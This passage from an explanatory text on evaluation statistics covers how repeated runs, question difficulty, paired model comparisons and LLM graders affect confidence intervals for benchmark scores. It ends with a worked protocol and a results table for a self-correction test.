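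Take again the model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, so that *B* is 0.09 and *W* is 0.15. The table shows what 500 answers buy, with 95% margins in percentage points:

| Questions × runs | Margin for new questions of the same kind | Margin if every run counts as a separate question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | ±4.3 | ±4.3 |
| 100 × 5 | ±6.8 | ±4.3 |
| 50 × 10 | ±9.0 | ±4.3 |
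| 10 × 50 | ±18.9 | ±4.3 |

The last column is wrong in every row but the top one. If a model gets a hard question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong the other four times too, so five answers to one question provide much less information than answers to five different questions. If the tester cares only about these particular questions, the difficulty of other questions doesn't matter and the margin is ±3.4 in all four cases.

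Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured variation between runs and between problems for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs of each. Treating the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those 99 problems alone. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model.

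If questions cost nothing, one run of each gives the most precise average. Good questions are expensive, however, because somebody has to write and check them. With $c_q$ for the cost of a question and $c_r$ for the cost of a run, the best number of runs is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{W\,c_q}{B\,c_r}}$$

For Zhou and colleagues' data, this comes to about five runs if adding a new problem takes as many resources as 100 runs. They used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably increase *W* and make more runs worthwhile.

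Measuring consistency requires running at least some questions more than once. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating only a random subset. With 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 answers, they run every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. They then use the share of pairs that disagree to bound how far the score could be from the average over all the planned runs. On recorded results from a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals than picking runs at random in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals apply only to the tasks in the test, not to new ones.

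Another option is to give extra runs to the questions with the most variable results. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation needs a theory of capability, proposes a small first round followed by extra runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. A small first round can easily mislead, though. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, three runs will give identical results 73% of the time, and the rule would then give that question no more runs. Every question should therefore get a minimum number of runs in the second round too.

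Paraphrases need the same care as repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles them by resampling whole questions. Thousands of times, a program draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the wordings and runs of each question together, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the scores give the confidence interval.

Related questions belong in the same group. Peng and colleagues' 97 tasks come from 15 factory cases, so they resample whole cases rather than individual tasks. Fifteen groups are few for this method, and in their simulation its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92% of the time. Intervals from a *t* distribution contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

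### Comparing two models

Two models should answer the same questions, and the tester should compare them question by question. Imagine a test of 200 questions on which model A gets 140 right and model B gets 130. Both are right on 120, only A on 20, only B on 10, and neither on 50. Treating the scores as if they came from different tests gives a difference of 5 points with a margin of ±9.2. The paired calculation starts from the difference $d_i$ on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1:

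$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d_i)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1475}{200}} = 0.027$$

The margin is now ±5.3. Pairing removes the effect of difficulty that the two models share, but the evidence for A still falls just short of the usual standard.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that pairing and averaging over many runs work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems have to differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to separate them. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

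Wang's advice to repeat runs is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition gains little, because Zhou and colleagues were estimating one model's score. Differences in difficulty between questions cause most of the variation in such a score. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of that variation, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of what remains. Wang also found that variation between runs was usually the larger part at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, well above the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used.

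Wang's rule for planning evaluations is that, with one run per question, the standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is their approximate accuracy and $N$ is the number of questions. An evaluation would then need about 500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between two models near 80% accuracy. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does such calculations and also handles clustered questions.

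The same paired approach works for consistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) records whether a model solved each task in every run, then tests whether more tasks joined the group solved every time than left it.

A leaderboard involves many comparisons at once. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about four pairs would look different by chance at the usual 5% level. A correction for multiple comparisons, which evalci also offers, guards against this. In Zhou and colleagues' test of 16 models, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to tell apart even without this correction.

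These measurements assume that the grader is right. If another language model does the grading, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions add errors that grading more answers doesn't reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports two applications in which ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out these errors. A larger test with a single grader can therefore make a wrong result look more certain. To account for these errors, researchers can grade a sample with several models and several versions of the instructions, and include the differences in the confidence interval.

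### A protocol

The following steps would suit a test of whether models overlook unstated requirements, as in the car wash question. The numbers are examples.

1. **Fix the set-up and the scoring rule before the first run.** Record the exact model version, system prompt, temperature or thinking level, length limit, search and memory settings, and dates. Decide how the program will extract answers and what happens to a response that contains two.

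2. **Write questions in groups.** One group could be an everyday situation in three wordings, plus a related version in three wordings where the requirement is gone, such as going to the car wash for a gift card. With 100 situations, that makes 600 prompts.

3. **Run a small pilot.** Three runs on 20 situations give rough values for the two kinds of variation and turn up most problems with answer extraction. Three runs of everything would then come to 1,800 answers per model. For the intervals they still count as 100 situations.

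4. **Test all the models on the same prompts over the same days.** Mix the order, so that an update or a busy server doesn't affect only one of them. Use a fresh conversation for every attempt.

5. **Compare a model with itself.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a comparison of two samples from one model, where the right result is no difference. If the test finds one anyway, the intervals are too narrow or the provider has changed the model.

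6. **Calculate intervals by resampling whole situations.** Use paired differences between models, and correct for the number of comparisons.

7. **Report consistency next to accuracy.** Give the share of situations in which the model was always right, sometimes right and always wrong, separately for the original and the related versions. Add pass^3 for single wordings, so that readers can separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs.

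8. **Report first and final answers, and the direction of every change.** Count unreadable answers separately, and compare the repair and damage rates with the fresh-draw baseline.

The 100 attempts at one question from the discussion of scoring rules would give these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 65 of 100 | 55–74% |
| Final answer right | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
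| Repair rate | 20 of 35 (57%) | 41–72% |
| Damage rate | 5 of 65 (8%) | 3–17% |

The interval for the repair rate is the widest because only 35 attempts began with a wrong answer. An accurate model makes few errors to correct, so a test of self-correction needs many more attempts than a test of accuracy.
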